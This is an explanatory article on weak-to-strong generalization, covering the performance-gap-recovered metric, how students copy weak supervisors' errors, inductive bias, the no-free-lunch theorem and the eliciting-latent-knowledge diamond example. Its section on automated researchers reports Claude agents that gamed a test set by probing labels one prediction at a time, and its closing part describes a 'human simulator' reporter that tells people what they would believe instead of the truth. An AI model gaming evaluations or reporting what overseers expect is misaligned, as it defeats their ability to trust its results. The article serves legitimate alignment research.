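# How weak-to-strong generalization depends on the student's inductive biases

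## What does a weak-to-strong result report, and what would a guarantee have to say?

Weak-to-strong generalization is the finding that a capable machine-learning model, trained on labels from a less capable one, often becomes more accurate than the model that labeled its data. A label is the answer attached to a training example, such as "correct" or "incorrect" for a proposed solution to a problem. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI (2023) designed the experiment in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* to approximate a problem that nobody can yet study directly. Developers steer language models largely through human judgments of their outputs. If a future model writes a million lines of intricate code, people will not be able to judge reliably whether the code is safe to run, and some of their labels will be wrong. In the experiment, a small model stands in for the fallible human and a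 large model stands in for the superhuman model.

Training rewards the large model for matching the small model's labels, including the wrong ones, so it could learn to reproduce the small model's mistakes. But a large model already has a good grasp of many tasks from pretraining (the long first phase in which it learns from a large amount of data), so the weak labels may only have to indicate which task the developers want. Both outcomes are compatible with the training objective, so it is not obvious in advance which one will occur.

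### The experiment and its score

The procedure requires a task with known correct answers. Researchers split the dataset in half, keeping related examples, such as several answers to one question, in the same half. They then fine-tune a small pretrained model (train it further on this one task) using the correct labels of the first half. This model is the weak supervisor, and its accuracy on a separate test set is the weak performance.

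Next, the weak supervisor labels the second half. It has not trained on these examples, so its labels contain the kind of mistakes it makes on new data. In Burns and colleagues' language tasks, the labels are probabilities ("70% likely to be correct") rather than yes-or-no verdicts. The researchers then fine-tune a large pretrained model on these labels alone to produce the strong student.

Finally, they fine-tune the same large pretrained model on correct labels. Its test performance is the strong ceiling, an estimate of how well the large model can do this task with correct supervision. The experiment is meant to represent a situation in which nobody has the correct labels, so nobody could compute the ceiling or score the student.

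Burns and colleagues combine the three performances into one number, the performance gap recovered (PGR), which *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) writes out as a fraction:

PGR = (student performance − weak performance) / (strong ceiling − weak performance)

Suppose the weak supervisor is right on 60% of test inputs, the student on 72% and the ceiling model on 80%. The gap between supervisor and ceiling is 20 percentage points and the student has closed 12 of them, so the PGR is 12/20 = 0.6. A student that matches its supervisor scores 0, one that reaches the ceiling scores 1, and one that does worse than its supervisor scores below 0.

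The fraction is relative, so it is easy to misread. A supervisor at 90%, a student at 93% and a ceiling at 95% also give 0.6, although this student errs on 7% of inputs and the student in the first example errs on 28%. A student with a PGR of 1 can still make errors, since it only matches the accuracy of the ceiling model, which in the first example is wrong on a fifth of the test. When the supervisor and ceiling are only two points apart, a one-point change in the student's accuracy changes the PGR by 0.5.

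Accuracy is already a mean over test inputs, and published figures usually summarize results across datasets or tasks as well. Burns and colleagues take the median PGR across 22 datasets for their language tasks, and *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2025) reports PGR averaged over classification tasks. Measured values differ a good deal from one kind of task to another.

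### Two students with the same score

One ability that Burns and colleagues want to elicit from a superhuman model is detecting security holes and backdoors in code. Suppose a test set has 1,000 programs, half of them secure and half not, and 20 of the insecure ones contain a deliberately planted backdoor. The weak supervisor classifies 600 programs correctly, and its 400 mistakes include labeling all 20 backdoored programs "secure". Training on such a supervisor's labels could produce either of the following two students.

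| | Student A | Student B |
|---|---|---|
| Programs classified correctly | 720 | 720 |
| Supervisor's errors corrected | 300 | 120 |
| Supervisor's errors copied | 100 | 280 |
| New errors of the student's own | 180 | 0 |
| Agreement with the supervisor | 52% | 88% |
| Backdoors detected | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |

With the ceiling at 80%, both students have a PGR of 0.6. All of Student B's errors come from imitation, the reproduction of the supervisor's errors along with its correct labels. Student A imitates far less and makes many mistakes that its supervisor did not make. The last row probably matters most to someone deciding which programs to run, but it does not affect PGR. The number of copied errors also does not determine which errors are copied. A student could copy 280 errors and still catch every backdoor if the 120 it corrects include those 20.

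The agreement row is the only one a developer can compute without correct labels, by comparing the student's answers with the supervisor's. The misfit is the share of answers on which the two disagree (48% for Student A, 12% for Student B). Misfit alone does not show whether the student disagreed where the supervisor was wrong.

### Inductive bias

Which of these students a developer gets depends on the learner's inductive bias. An inductive bias is whatever makes a learner prefer one function over another when both fit the training data equally well, or prefer a simple function over one that fits the data better. Architecture, pretraining and the details of the training procedure all contribute to it.

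*Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (Liu, Dong and Lei, 2025) uses a standard example, photographs of cows and camels. Cows mostly stand in pastures and camels in deserts. Suppose that this holds without exception in the training set. One function classifies each photograph by the shape of the animal. Another uses only the background, answering "cow" for grass and "camel" for sand. Both give the same answer on every training photograph, so they have the same training error. On a photograph of a cow on a beach, the first answers "cow" and the second answers "camel". The training data don't determine which function the model learns, so whether it classifies this cow correctly depends on which one the learner favors.

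Weak supervision makes the case harder. Suppose the training set now contains 1,000 photographs, 50 of which show a cow on sand, and a weak supervisor that relies on the background labels them all. It labels those 50 cows as camels. The background function fits all 1,000 labels, while the animal function, which is correct, contradicts 50 of them. The data now favor the wrong function instead of leaving the choice open. If a student still learns the animal function, it disagrees with 5% of its training labels, and only its inductive bias can explain why. The definition needs its second half because a student can correct its supervisor only by fitting the labels worse than it could have.

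### The form of a guarantee

An experiment reports that certain students, trained by certain supervisors, reached certain accuracies. A guarantee is a claim about cases that nobody has tried, and its content lies in how wide a range of cases it covers. Written out in full, a strong one would have this form:

*There is a training method such that, for every learner in a class L and every weak supervisor whose errors belong to a class E, with probability at least 1 − δ over the training randomness, the trained student is correct on every input in a set X.*

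Training randomness is the randomness in a run's initial parameter values, data order and sample, and δ is the failure probability that the claim allows. Anyone who offers a guarantee must specify L, E, X and δ. The claim weakens as the classes shrink or δ grows. It also weakens if its last clause becomes "errs on at most a fraction ε of inputs drawn from a given distribution", because the permitted errors may then all be on the backdoors.

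The training method comes before the learner in the guarantee, so the same method has to work for every learner. If the sentence instead began "for every learner there is a training method", a developer would have to know the learner's biases to pick the right method, and those biases are in doubt.

The order of "with high probability" and "for every input" also changes what a guarantee means. Suppose there are 100 inputs, and training always leaves the student wrong on exactly one of them, with each equally likely to be the one. The student is correct on any given input with probability 0.99, so the claim "for every input, with high probability, the student is correct" is true. But the student is never correct on all 100 inputs, so the claim "with high probability, for every input, the student is correct" is false.

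### Four things that can go as badly as possible

Worst-case assurance can mean assurance about the worst case over inputs, supervisor errors, inductive biases or training runs. A method can be safe in one of these respects and fail badly in another.

The worst case over inputs is the finished student's performance on the input it handles least well. This is the natural standard when someone may search for failures. A person trying to get a backdoor past a classifier, for example, will submit whatever program the classifier misjudges, however rare such programs are in the test set. Liu and colleagues measure a partial version of this worst case. Besides average accuracy, they report worst-group accuracy, which is the student's accuracy on the group of inputs it handles least well. A group might be defined by an unusual background. If the backdoored programs form their own group, Student B's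 worst-group accuracy is zero. Computing this measure requires named groups and correct labels for their members. PGR cannot replace it because PGR is calculated from overall accuracies.

Supervisors of equal accuracy can also err in very different ways. Burns and colleagues constructed several sets of labels with the same error rate by flipping correct labels at random, on the longest examples, or on the examples that the strong ceiling model got right with the most confidence. A student can learn the rule "long examples get the opposite answer" from the labels, whereas random flips follow no rule. Yet each set enters the PGR formula with the same weak performance. *Accuracy Is Not Value* (Li and Cai, 2026) similarly argues that a supervisor's accuracy alone does not determine its value to a given student, which depends on which of the supervisor's errors the student still makes after training.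 A worst case over supervisor errors would have to include the mistakes of tired or misled people, which the mistakes of small language models may represent poorly.

A third worst case ranges over inductive biases. It requires a method to work for every learner that could be trained on the data, including the one that most favors imitation. Experiments cover little of this range. The language models in the main study of Burns and colleagues share one general architecture and one pretraining dataset, and differ mainly in pretraining compute, which spans seven orders of magnitude. An average over these students therefore describes only a group of similar learners. Burns and colleagues caution that superhuman models could develop inductive biases qualitatively different from those of today's models, and that models with a good internal picture of human behavior may find human errors easier to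 copy. They also conjecture that, of two strong models equally good at a task, the one that better imitates its supervisor's labels will generalize less well under plain fine-tuning.

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano uses this third worst case as his working standard. He writes in *My research methodology* that most techniques for preventing a model from deceiving its developers depend on facts about what neural networks learn, how they generalize and how they change with scale. He looks for algorithms that would succeed however those facts turn out, and rejects a proposal as soon as he can tell a plausible story in which it fails. The story has to be plausible because no method can meet the requirement if the biases are unrestricted.

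The average can also hide differences between training runs. Suppose ten runs use the same learner, supervisor and test set but different random seeds, and nine students reach 74% while the tenth reaches 54%. The mean is 72%, so the average PGR is again 0.6, the same as if all ten had reached that score. But the tenth student is worse than its supervisor, with a PGR of −0.3, and a developer who trains once may get that student.

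How much the tenth run should worry anyone depends on what selects it. Buck Shlegeris, another alignment researcher, draws this distinction in *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment*. An adversary searches for the worst option, so even one bad option is a problem. The training process does not search for harmful models, so the risk depends on how common they are among the models it might produce. When runs vary by chance, δ bounds that frequency, and you can't work it out from an average PGR.

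## How much of the supervisor's error do students copy in experiments?

Students in the original experiments usually outperformed their supervisors but still copied a large share of their mistakes. Burns and colleagues fine-tuned models from the GPT-4 family on three kinds of task. The first was a set of 22 language datasets on subjects such as ethics, commonsense reasoning and sentiment, all converted into yes-or-no questions on which guessing scores 50%. The second was chess puzzles, in which the model has to give the best move in a position. The third was reward modeling, which means predicting which of two chatbot responses a person preferred.

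### What plain fine-tuning recovered

Plain fine-tuning on weak labels gave a positive PGR in nearly every setting, but how high it was depended heavily on the task. On the language tasks, PGR rose with the size of the student and often exceeded 0.5 for the largest ones. On chess, PGR fell as the student grew. It was close to zero with the smallest supervisors and could exceed 0.4 when supervisor and student were close in size. Fine-tuning on the weak labels made some chess students less accurate. In reward modeling, PGR was usually about 0.1 and almost never above 0.2.

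The paper gives two different figures for the typical performance gap recovered (PGR) on the language tasks. Its introduction says that GPT-4 typically recovers about half the gap with a supervisor at the level of GPT-2, a much older and smaller model. A later passage gives a median of about 0.25 for the smallest supervisor and the largest student. In both passages, an additional training term called the confidence loss raises PGR to nearly 0.8, so its benefit is either 30 or 55 points. These figures are medians over datasets, not averages over repeated runs, and the results for individual datasets range from almost full recovery to cases in which the confidence loss reduces accuracy.

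A small image experiment shows the same effect outside language models. AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, labeled 40,000 photographs for two newer models that had never trained on category labels. AlexNet was right on 56.6% of test images. One student reached 60.7% with a ceiling of 63.7%, and the other reached 64.2% with a ceiling of 74.9%. The more accurate student has the lower PGR (0.42 against 0.58) because the gap between AlexNet's accuracy and its ceiling was larger.

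### How the confidence loss works

The confidence loss rewards the student for standing by its own answers, including those that contradict the weak labels. For a yes-or-no question x, let f(x) be the probability that the student assigns to "yes", f_w(x) the supervisor's probability, and f̂(x) the student's own answer rounded to 0 or 1. The loss is

L = (1 − α) · CE(f(x), f_w(x)) + α · CE(f(x), f̂(x))

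CE is the cross-entropy, a penalty that is smallest when the student's probability equals the target. The weight α sets how much the student's own answer counts. The two terms add up to a single cross-entropy with a blended target, (1 − α) · f_w(x) + α · f̂(x).

Suppose the supervisor gives "yes" a probability of 0.3 and the student gives it 0.8. Plain fine-tuning pulls the student toward 0.3, and so toward the supervisor's answer of "no". With α = 0.75, the target becomes 0.25 × 0.3 + 0.75 × 1 = 0.825. This is slightly above the student's 0.8, so training moves the student further from the supervisor.

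Burns and colleagues start with α at zero, so the student first learns from the weak labels what the task is. Over the first fifth of training, they raise α to 0.75 for the largest students and 0.5 for the others. They also set the rounding threshold so that exactly half of each batch rounds to "yes", which builds in the assumption that the two answers are equally common.

The calculation is the same whether the student or the supervisor is right. If the supervisor's 30% was the better judgment, the loss reinforces the student's mistake. The method therefore helps when the student's own predictions are more reliable than the labels they override. This is consistent with the results, in which the confidence loss helped most when the student was much larger than the supervisor and did slightly worse than plain fine-tuning for smaller students.

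### Counting the copied errors

On yes-or-no questions, three overall figures are enough to calculate how many errors a student copied. Let w be the supervisor's accuracy, s the student's accuracy, A the share of inputs on which they agree, and c the share on which the student repeats a supervisor error. Agreement consists of the inputs that both get right plus the copied errors. The student's accuracy consists of the inputs that both get right plus the errors it corrected, which come to (1 − w) − c. Subtracting one from the other gives A − s = 2c − (1 − w), and so

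c = (A − s + 1 − w) / 2

For Student A in the backdoor example, this is (0.52 − 0.72 + 0.40) / 2 = 0.10, which matches the 100 copied errors in 1,000 programs. The formula also implies that a student has copied more than half of its supervisor's errors exactly when it agrees with the supervisor more often than it is right.

Burns and colleagues found that students consistently agreed with their supervisors at high rates after plain fine-tuning, often noticeably above the supervisor's accuracy. Agreement above that accuracy proves some copying, since a student that agrees with a 60%-accurate supervisor on 75% of inputs must share its errors on at least 15% of inputs. They report agreement below the student's accuracy only in the handful of settings where the confidence loss worked best. By the test above, students on the other language tasks apparently copied half or more of their supervisors'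 errors.

Larger students copied the supervisor less. On the language tasks, agreement between student and supervisor fell as the student grew, most clearly on the inputs that the supervisor got wrong. Overall agreement also fell with size on chess and reward modeling. This is surprising, because a larger model has more capacity to fit whatever labels it trains on. Burns and colleagues suggest that pretrained models have difficulty fitting the errors of smaller ones, at least when fine-tuned on limited data.

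Agreement on errors might also fall with size because larger models make fewer mistakes of their own. A student can share an error that it didn't learn from the labels if it would have made the same mistake anyway. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, provide figures that help separate the two causes. They paired four weak models of 1 to 3 billion parameters with three strong models of 7 to 9 billion, and trained each pair on 15 of the language tasks from the original study.

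| Model | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Strong model before training | 75.1% |
| Weak supervisor | 79.2% |
| Student trained on weak labels | 82.5% |
| Ceiling model trained on correct labels | 86.3% |
| Inputs that the supervisor or the ceiling model gets right | 89.2% |

The supervisor erred on 20.8% of inputs. The ceiling model, which is the strong model trained on correct labels, also erred on about half of these (10.8% of all inputs). A student that repeats those shared errors may therefore not have learned them from its supervisor.

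The other half of these inputs are better evidence about imitation, because the strong model could get them right and the weak labels were wrong. The student was right on 71.9% of them, so it repeated the supervisor's mistake in roughly 28% of cases. Goel and colleagues also looked at inputs that the supervisor got right and the ceiling model got wrong. The student was right on 42.2% of these, which they attribute to knowledge passing from supervisor to student. That reading is probably too strong. Two runs of the same model on correct labels would also disagree on some inputs, and the study has only one run for each pair and task (180 in total), so it can't measure how much runs differ by chance.

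### Students that resemble their supervisors

If shared errors don't all come from the labels, the resemblance between supervisor and student before training should say something about the outcome. Goel and colleagues measured it with a score that corrects for chance:

similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Two unrelated models that are each 80% accurate will agree on 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of yes-or-no questions. If they actually agree on 84%, their similarity score is (0.84 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.5. The full version of the score, called Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement, uses the models' probabilities instead of their final answers.

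Students gained more on tasks where they resembled their supervisor less. The correlation between similarity and gain was −0.85, but it shrank to −0.35 once the researchers controlled for the difference in accuracy between supervisor and student, so much of the raw correlation reflects that difference. Gain here means the student's improvement over its own starting accuracy, so a student can gain without beating its supervisor. The result also doesn't establish that lower similarity causes larger gains. According to the paper, showing that would require a way to make a model less similar to another without making it less capable.

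The same study compared 130 language models on two collections of difficult questions and found that more capable models make more similar mistakes, even when they come from different developers. This is compatible with the finding that larger students copy less, because Burns and colleagues kept a small supervisor fixed and made the student larger, whereas Goel and colleagues compared models of similar accuracy with each other. The two results suggest that a capable supervisor may correct the student less than its accuracy implies, if the student shares the supervisor's remaining errors.

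### Errors that follow a rule

Small language models make only one kind of mistake, so Burns and colleagues also built supervisors whose errors they could control. They ran each question in SciQ, a set of science questions, through a mid-sized model to obtain the model's internal representation of it, a long list of numbers. Both supervisor and student were linear classifiers, which multiply each number by a weight and add up the results. The supervisor could use only the first k numbers and the student could use all of them, so the student could reproduce its supervisor exactly by giving the remaining numbers a weight of zero. The supervisor trained on 10,000 examples and labeled another 13,000 for the student.

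With these labels, the student hardly improved on its supervisor, and it agreed with the weak labels much more often than they were correct. It did not copy them perfectly, probably because it trained on limited data with a mild penalty on large weights.

The researchers then replaced the supervisor's errors with random ones, flipping correct labels until the error rate matched the supervisor's. This time the student became much more accurate than its labels. If someone flips 30% of labels at random, about 70% of the labels in any group of similar questions are still right, so the rule that fits best is close to the correct one.

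In the third version, they took the labels of a supervisor that used 300 of the numbers and flipped some of the labels at random. The student was about as accurate as that supervisor had been before the flips. It filtered out the random flips, which it could not predict, and kept the supervisor's predictable errors.

The first two versions had the same student and equally accurate supervisors, but only one produced a real improvement, which shows that the structure of the supervisor's errors can determine the outcome. The experiment was small, with one dataset and linear classifiers, so it doesn't show how predictable real supervisors' errors are.

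A further test made copying easy for full language models. To every prompt, the researchers added a sentence stating whether the supervisor had labeled the answer as correct, and asked the model for its own view. The weak labels stayed the same, but the student could reproduce them by reading the prompt. Average PGR dropped from about 0.2 to 0.002 (± 0.003) with plain fine-tuning and from about 0.8 to 0.046 (± 0.108) with the confidence loss, although the loss still helped on several tasks. This is an extreme case because the prompt also included the supervisor's label at test time.

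How long the student trains also matters. When the student was much larger than the supervisor, its accuracy often rose and then fell well before it had seen every training example once. The student seems to learn the task first and the supervisor's errors later. On the language tasks, stopping when accuracy peaked would have given a PGR 15 percentage points higher than training to the end, and 10 points higher than stopping based on agreement with held-out weak labels. In reward modeling, the gain was about 5 points. Finding the peak requires correct labels, so this method can measure the harm from training too long but can't prevent it when only weak labels are available.

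The pattern changed with the kind of error. Students picked up the errors much faster when the researchers mislabeled the longest examples. When the errors were random label flips, the students' accuracy often kept improving throughout training.

### Errors that fall on one group

A supervisor's predictable errors often fall on a particular kind of input. Liu and colleagues studied this with four image datasets in which most pictures share a misleading cue. In the Waterbirds dataset, for example, the background usually matches the type of bird, and the 5% of training pictures in which it doesn't are the minority group. They varied the share of minority pictures separately in the supervisor's training data and in the pictures it labeled for the student. They tested up to ten pairs of pretrained models on each dataset and trained only the final classification layer.

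When the supervisor had learned from balanced data, students gained more as the share of minority pictures in their own data rose toward half. The gain shrank as that share rose if the supervisor had learned from the original, lopsided data, although students with equally lopsided data still beat their supervisors on average. The pattern held for average accuracy and, in the three datasets with a clearly defined worst group, for accuracy on that group.

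A more representative set of pictures probably helps less because a supervisor that relies on the background mislabels minority pictures consistently, so adding more of them gives the student more examples of the same mistake. A larger dataset would not necessarily help. In Liu and colleagues' linear model, a supervisor trained with 40% minority examples can produce a student worse than itself if the student's data contain 10% minority examples, however many examples the supervisor labels. This happens when the groups are far enough apart and the two models represent the group difference in unrelated ways.

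They also propose a remedy, which is to train the student again after the usual training, using only the weak labels for the examples on which it is most confident. The loss in this second round limits the penalty for contradicting any one label. Average accuracy improved in 67 of 70 combinations of dataset, model pair and data balance. The relative changes, each averaged over several dataset sizes, ranged from −3.5% to +24.1%. Worst-group accuracy improved by 21.1% on Waterbirds but by only 3.8% on BFFHQ, a set of face photographs in which age and gender are linked.

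When the supervisor is biased and the student's data are balanced, selecting confident examples removes a disproportionate number of minority pictures. Part of the improvement therefore comes from the student avoiding some of the supervisor's errors by seeing less of the group they affect. The limited penalty also may not help in other settings on its own, since Burns and colleagues tried the same type of loss on language tasks and found no benefit.

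### Optimizing the score directly

The highest recent PGR comes from AI systems that searched for better training methods. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had nine Claude Opus 4.6 agents try to raise PGR on a dataset of human preferences between chat responses, using a supervisor with 0.5 billion parameters and a student with 4 billion. Two researchers had spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 after five days and about $18,000 in computing costs.

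That figure is the best of many attempts on the same test set. The agents could submit predictions for scoring as often as they liked, and Wen and colleagues acknowledge that this turned the test set into a validation set, which researchers use to choose between methods. Some agents worked out correct test labels by changing one prediction at a time and checking whether the score rose. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a summary of the project, says that the team detected and disqualified entries that gamed the setup.

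Results on other datasets are more informative. The best method reached 0.94 on checking mathematical answers and 0.47 on checking code, after some adjustment of its settings. The second-best reached 0.75 on mathematics but made results worse on code. Wen and colleagues attribute this difference to the second method's heavy reliance on the student's predictions before training, which were much weaker on code.

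Several of the discovered methods depend on the student in this way. One, with a PGR of 0.93, searches the student's internal representations for a signal that stays consistent when two chat responses swap places, and gives little weight to examples where that signal contradicts the weak label. Another, with a PGR of 0.78, estimates how likely the supervisor is to be wrong on each example and uses the student's own preference where the supervisor seems unreliable. Like the confidence loss, these methods reduce copying by relying more on the student, so its weaknesses affect their results.

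The team tried the second of these methods on Claude Sonnet 4, a much larger model, using the company's own training system. Accuracy rose by half a percentage point, which is within the noise. The model's initial preferences were too weak to correct many labels, though the team tested only one simple way of reading them out.

The agents also used the differences between training runs. In an extreme case, an agent trained models with many random seeds, kept the one that scored best, and used it to train the next generation of models. The method that scored 0.93 instead combines the predictions of models trained with 16 different seeds and discards the most extreme predictions.

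## Why is there no guarantee that covers every inductive bias?

A guarantee that covered every inductive bias would have to hold even for the learner most biased toward copying its supervisor. The training data can't rule out that learner, because the labels are the supervisor's own answers and a perfect copy of the supervisor fits them perfectly. Burns and colleagues acknowledge that imitation "is what we would naively train it to do".

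### The copying argument

Call the supervisor's function g and the correct function f. The supervisor labels n inputs, so the label of each training input x is g(x). Now suppose the student can represent g, meaning that some setting of its parameters gives the supervisor's answer on every input. With those parameters the student matches all n labels and has a training error of zero. The correct function has a higher training error, since it contradicts the labels wherever the supervisor was wrong. (When the labels are probabilities, the cross-entropy doesn't reach zero, but no function gets a lower value than one that reproduces the probabilities exactly.)

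A student can reach zero training error without learning g, because other functions fit the labels equally well. One of them gives the supervisor's answers on the n training inputs and the correct answers everywhere else. If the training inputs are a tiny share of all inputs, a student that learned this function would be right nearly all the time. The outcome therefore depends on which function the learner favors. A learner can favor g, in which case its student answers exactly as the supervisor does and the PGR is 0.

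No training method that uses only the inputs and the weak labels can guarantee that the student will correct its supervisor's mistakes. Suppose a supervisor rates chat responses and marks down all the long ones. The labels are right if the developers want short responses, but many are wrong if the developers don't care about length. The inputs and labels are the same either way, so the same method, learner and random seed produce the same student. Whether that student marks down long responses or ignores length, it will be wrong in one of the two cases. So when a method does correct a supervisor's mistakes, something other than the labels must have favored the right answer.

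### Correct labels and unseen inputs

A separate result limits what a learner can do even when every label is right. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David (2014), in *Understanding Machine Learning*, prove the textbook version of the no-free-lunch theorem. Take any learning algorithm for yes-or-no questions, and any training-set size m that is less than half the number of possible inputs. Then there is a distribution of labeled examples with two properties:

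- some function answers every example correctly;
- with probability at least 1/7 over the draw of m training examples, the function that the algorithm returns is wrong on at least 1/8 of the distribution.

In this statement, the distribution can depend on the algorithm. Every algorithm therefore fails on some task, but another algorithm could succeed on that task without any data by always returning the correct function for it.

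The proof picks 2m of the possible inputs and ignores the rest. With m = 2, that leaves four inputs, a, b, c and d, which the distribution makes equally likely. There are 2⁴ = 16 ways to assign "yes" or "no" to them, and any of the 16 could be the correct function. Suppose the algorithm receives the correct labels of a and b. Four of the 16 functions agree with those labels, and they differ only on c and d:

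| Correct labels of c and d | Errors if the algorithm predicts "yes" for both |
|---|---|
| yes, yes | 0 |
| yes, no | 1 |
| no, yes | 1 |
| no, no | 2 |

The average is one error in four inputs, or 1/4. Any other prediction gives the same average, because whatever the algorithm predicts for c and d, each prediction is wrong for half of the remaining functions. If the draw picks the same input twice, three inputs are unseen and the average is higher. So for every draw, the error averaged over the 16 functions is at least 1/4. An average can't exceed its largest term, so the algorithm's expected error must be 1/4 or more for at least one function.

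The last step is to go from the expected error to a probability. An error rate is at most 1, so if it is at least 1/8 with probability p, its expected value is at most p + (1 − p)/8. For the expected value to be 1/4 or more, p must be at least 1/7. *No-free-lunch theorem for machine learning* (Hirata, 2026) gives the whole proof in a form that a computer can check.

The bound rises as the training set covers a smaller share of the inputs. If there are at least k times as many inputs as training examples, the algorithm has an expected error of at least 1/2 − 1/(2k) on some task. With k = 100 this is 0.495, which is hardly better than guessing.

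*The Lack of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms* (Wolpert, 1996) gives an older version of the result, which compares algorithms by their errors on inputs outside the training set. For any two algorithms, roughly speaking, there are as many correct functions on which the first has the lower expected error as there are on which the second does. This holds even if one algorithm uses cross-validation to select the method that did best on held-out data and the other selects the method that did worst. The result applies when an answer is either right or wrong. For other measures of error, such as squared distance from the correct value, Wolpert found that some algorithms do have an advantage before anyone knows the task. The comparison also counts every possible function equally, including the vast majority that follow no pattern, and the tasks people care about are not a random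 selection from that set.

The no-free-lunch theorem and the copying argument concern different failures. The theorem is about inputs outside the training set, so it applies even if every label is correct. The copying argument is about wrong labels, and a student could copy all of them even if the training set contained every possible input. Adding labels from a weak supervisor leaves fewer unseen inputs but also gives the student more of the supervisor's mistakes to copy.

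Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David answer the theorem with prior knowledge, which a developer can express by restricting the functions the learner may return. Such a restriction helps against copying the supervisor only if it excludes the supervisor's function and keeps the correct function or one close to it.

### How data can outweigh a favorable bias

A learner can start out favoring the truth and still end up copying the supervisor. For example, a Bayesian learner gives each hypothesis a probability before seeing any data (the prior), then for each new label multiplies that probability by the probability the hypothesis had assigned to the label. Suppose the learner compares two hypotheses about the weak labels. Under the truth hypothesis, each label is wrong at random with probability 0.1. Under the copy hypothesis, each label is exactly what the supervisor would answer. The supervisor in fact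 errs on 10% of inputs.

It is convenient to count in bits. A hypothesis that gives a label probability p loses log₂(1/p) bits when that label appears, and a lead of one bit means being twice as probable. The copy gives every label probability 1, so it loses nothing. The truth hypothesis loses log₂(1/0.9) = 0.152 bits on each correct label and log₂(1/0.1) = 3.322 bits on each wrong one. On average, the copy gains

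0.9 × 0.152 + 0.1 × 3.322 ≈ 0.47 bits per label

A learner with a very strong bias toward the truth might start with a prior penalty of 1,000 bits on the copy, which makes the truth hypothesis 2¹⁰⁰⁰ times as probable as the copy. After 1,000 labels, the truth hypothesis is still ahead by about 530 bits. Its lead is gone after about 2,130 labels, and after 3,000 the copy is ahead by about 400 bits.

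A more accurate supervisor postpones the change but doesn't prevent it. In each row below, the truth hypothesis assumes the supervisor's actual error rate.

| Supervisor's error rate | Copy's average gain per label | Labels that use up a 1,000-bit penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.881 bits | about 1,130 |
| 10% | 0.469 bits | about 2,130 |
| 1% | 0.081 bits | about 12,400 |
| 0.1% | 0.011 bits | about 87,700 |

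The calculation assumes that the penalty on the copy stays fixed as the labels accumulate. That is reasonable if the supervisor's errors follow a rule, such as "an animal on sand is a camel", because the rule is equally short for a hundred photographs or a million. Random errors follow no rule, so a hypothesis that predicted them would have to list which labels are wrong. At an error rate of 10%, the list takes about 0.47 bits per label, which is exactly what the hypothesis gains, so it never catches up. This fits the linear experiment, in which students filtered out random label flips and kept their supervisors' predictable errors.

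EleutherAI, an AI research group, interprets weak-to-strong generalization the same way. The labels are stronger evidence for the weak model's rules of thumb than for the truth, and the student improves on its supervisor because it gives the truth a higher prior. On this view, the improvement should depend on how much weak data the student sees. But neural networks don't calculate these probabilities, and the 1,000 bits are invented, so the example can't show when a real student would start to copy its supervisor.

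### Can a larger student represent its supervisor?

The copying argument assumes that the student can represent the supervisor's function, which a larger model can't necessarily do. *Weak-To-Strong Generalization* (November 2025), a post on the AI safety discussion site Alignment Forum, makes this point with coin flips. It shares its title with Burns and colleagues' paper but takes a Bayesian approach.

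Suppose the weak model gives probability 1/2 to "every flip lands heads" and 1/2 to "every flip lands tails". Sampling each label from it independently can produce a mixed sequence such as heads, tails, tails, heads. The student's hypotheses include both of the weak model's, but neither can explain a sequence that contains both heads and tails. To imitate the weak model, the student would also need the hypothesis "each flip is a fair coin", and having the other two doesn't guarantee that it has this one.

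A student may outperform its supervisor because it cannot represent the supervisor's inconsistency. If 90% of a supervisor's samples show good behavior and 10% show bad behavior, an exact imitator has to represent that mixture. A student that can represent only consistently good or consistently bad behavior, with some allowance for noise, will settle on the good behavior because it fits more of the samples.

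The post compares imitating a supervisor to emulating an old video-game console, which takes a computer far more powerful than the console. By this reasoning, a student must be much stronger than its supervisor before imitation is assured, and imitation should eventually return as the gap grows, at least with enough training data. It could return sooner if the student's pretraining data contained a lot of text from the weak model, because the student would already have a good model of how its supervisor answers.

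The trend measured so far is the opposite. In Burns and colleagues' experiments, agreement with the supervisor fell as the student grew, and the post's author admits not knowing what these results imply for larger gaps. A turning point could still lie beyond the range anyone has tested. The post doesn't estimate where, so its prediction is mainly useful as a reason to keep measuring agreement as models grow.

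As a remedy, the post also proposes treating each weak label as virtual evidence, which only shifts the odds between hypotheses. Ordinary Bayesian updating treats the label as certain and discards every hypothesis that conflicts with it. One piece of virtual evidence might double a claim's odds from 2 to 1 (a probability of 2/3) to 4 to 1 (a probability of 4/5). Softer updates alone only slow the student's progress toward imitation, because their combined effect can grow without limit. The proposal therefore also limits the total influence of the weak labels by making each further label count for less.

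In the worked example, if the weights of all the labels add up to at most 2,000 full labels, the copy can gain only about 940 bits, which is less than its penalty, however many labels arrive. But the limit can't be too low, because the learner also has to identify the task from the weak labels. Suppose the correct function starts 500 bits behind some unrelated function that predicts the labels no better than chance. The correct function gains about 0.53 bits per label on the unrelated one, so it needs about 940 full labels to catch up. The total would therefore have to lie between 940 and 2,130 full labels, and a developer wouldn't know either number without knowing the learner's biases.

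The post doesn't define how to measure a label's influence, and its author says the formal details are rushed. If the updates shrink too slowly, the student is still penalized for every disagreement with the weak labels. The author also doesn't think the proposal improves the chances of superhuman performance or of good performance on inputs unlike the training data.

### The human simulator and the direct translator

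*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes a version of the copying problem in which the supervisor is a person. An AI system protects a diamond in a vault. Part of the system, called the predictor, predicts what the vault's camera will show after each possible sequence of actions, and the system chooses actions whose predicted footage looks good to people. Some actions would let a thief take the diamond while the tampered camera still shows it in the vault. To predict this footage correctly, the predictor must represent the tampering in some form.

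The researchers imagine adding a second part, the reporter, which answers questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" using the predictor's internal state. They would train it on human answers about situations simple enough for people to judge. Two different reporters would do well in this training. The direct translator finds the predictor's representation of the diamond and translates it into human terms. The human simulator predicts what a person who saw the footage would answer. If a thief has taken the diamond but the footage still shows it in place, the direct translator answers "no" and the human simulator answers "yes".

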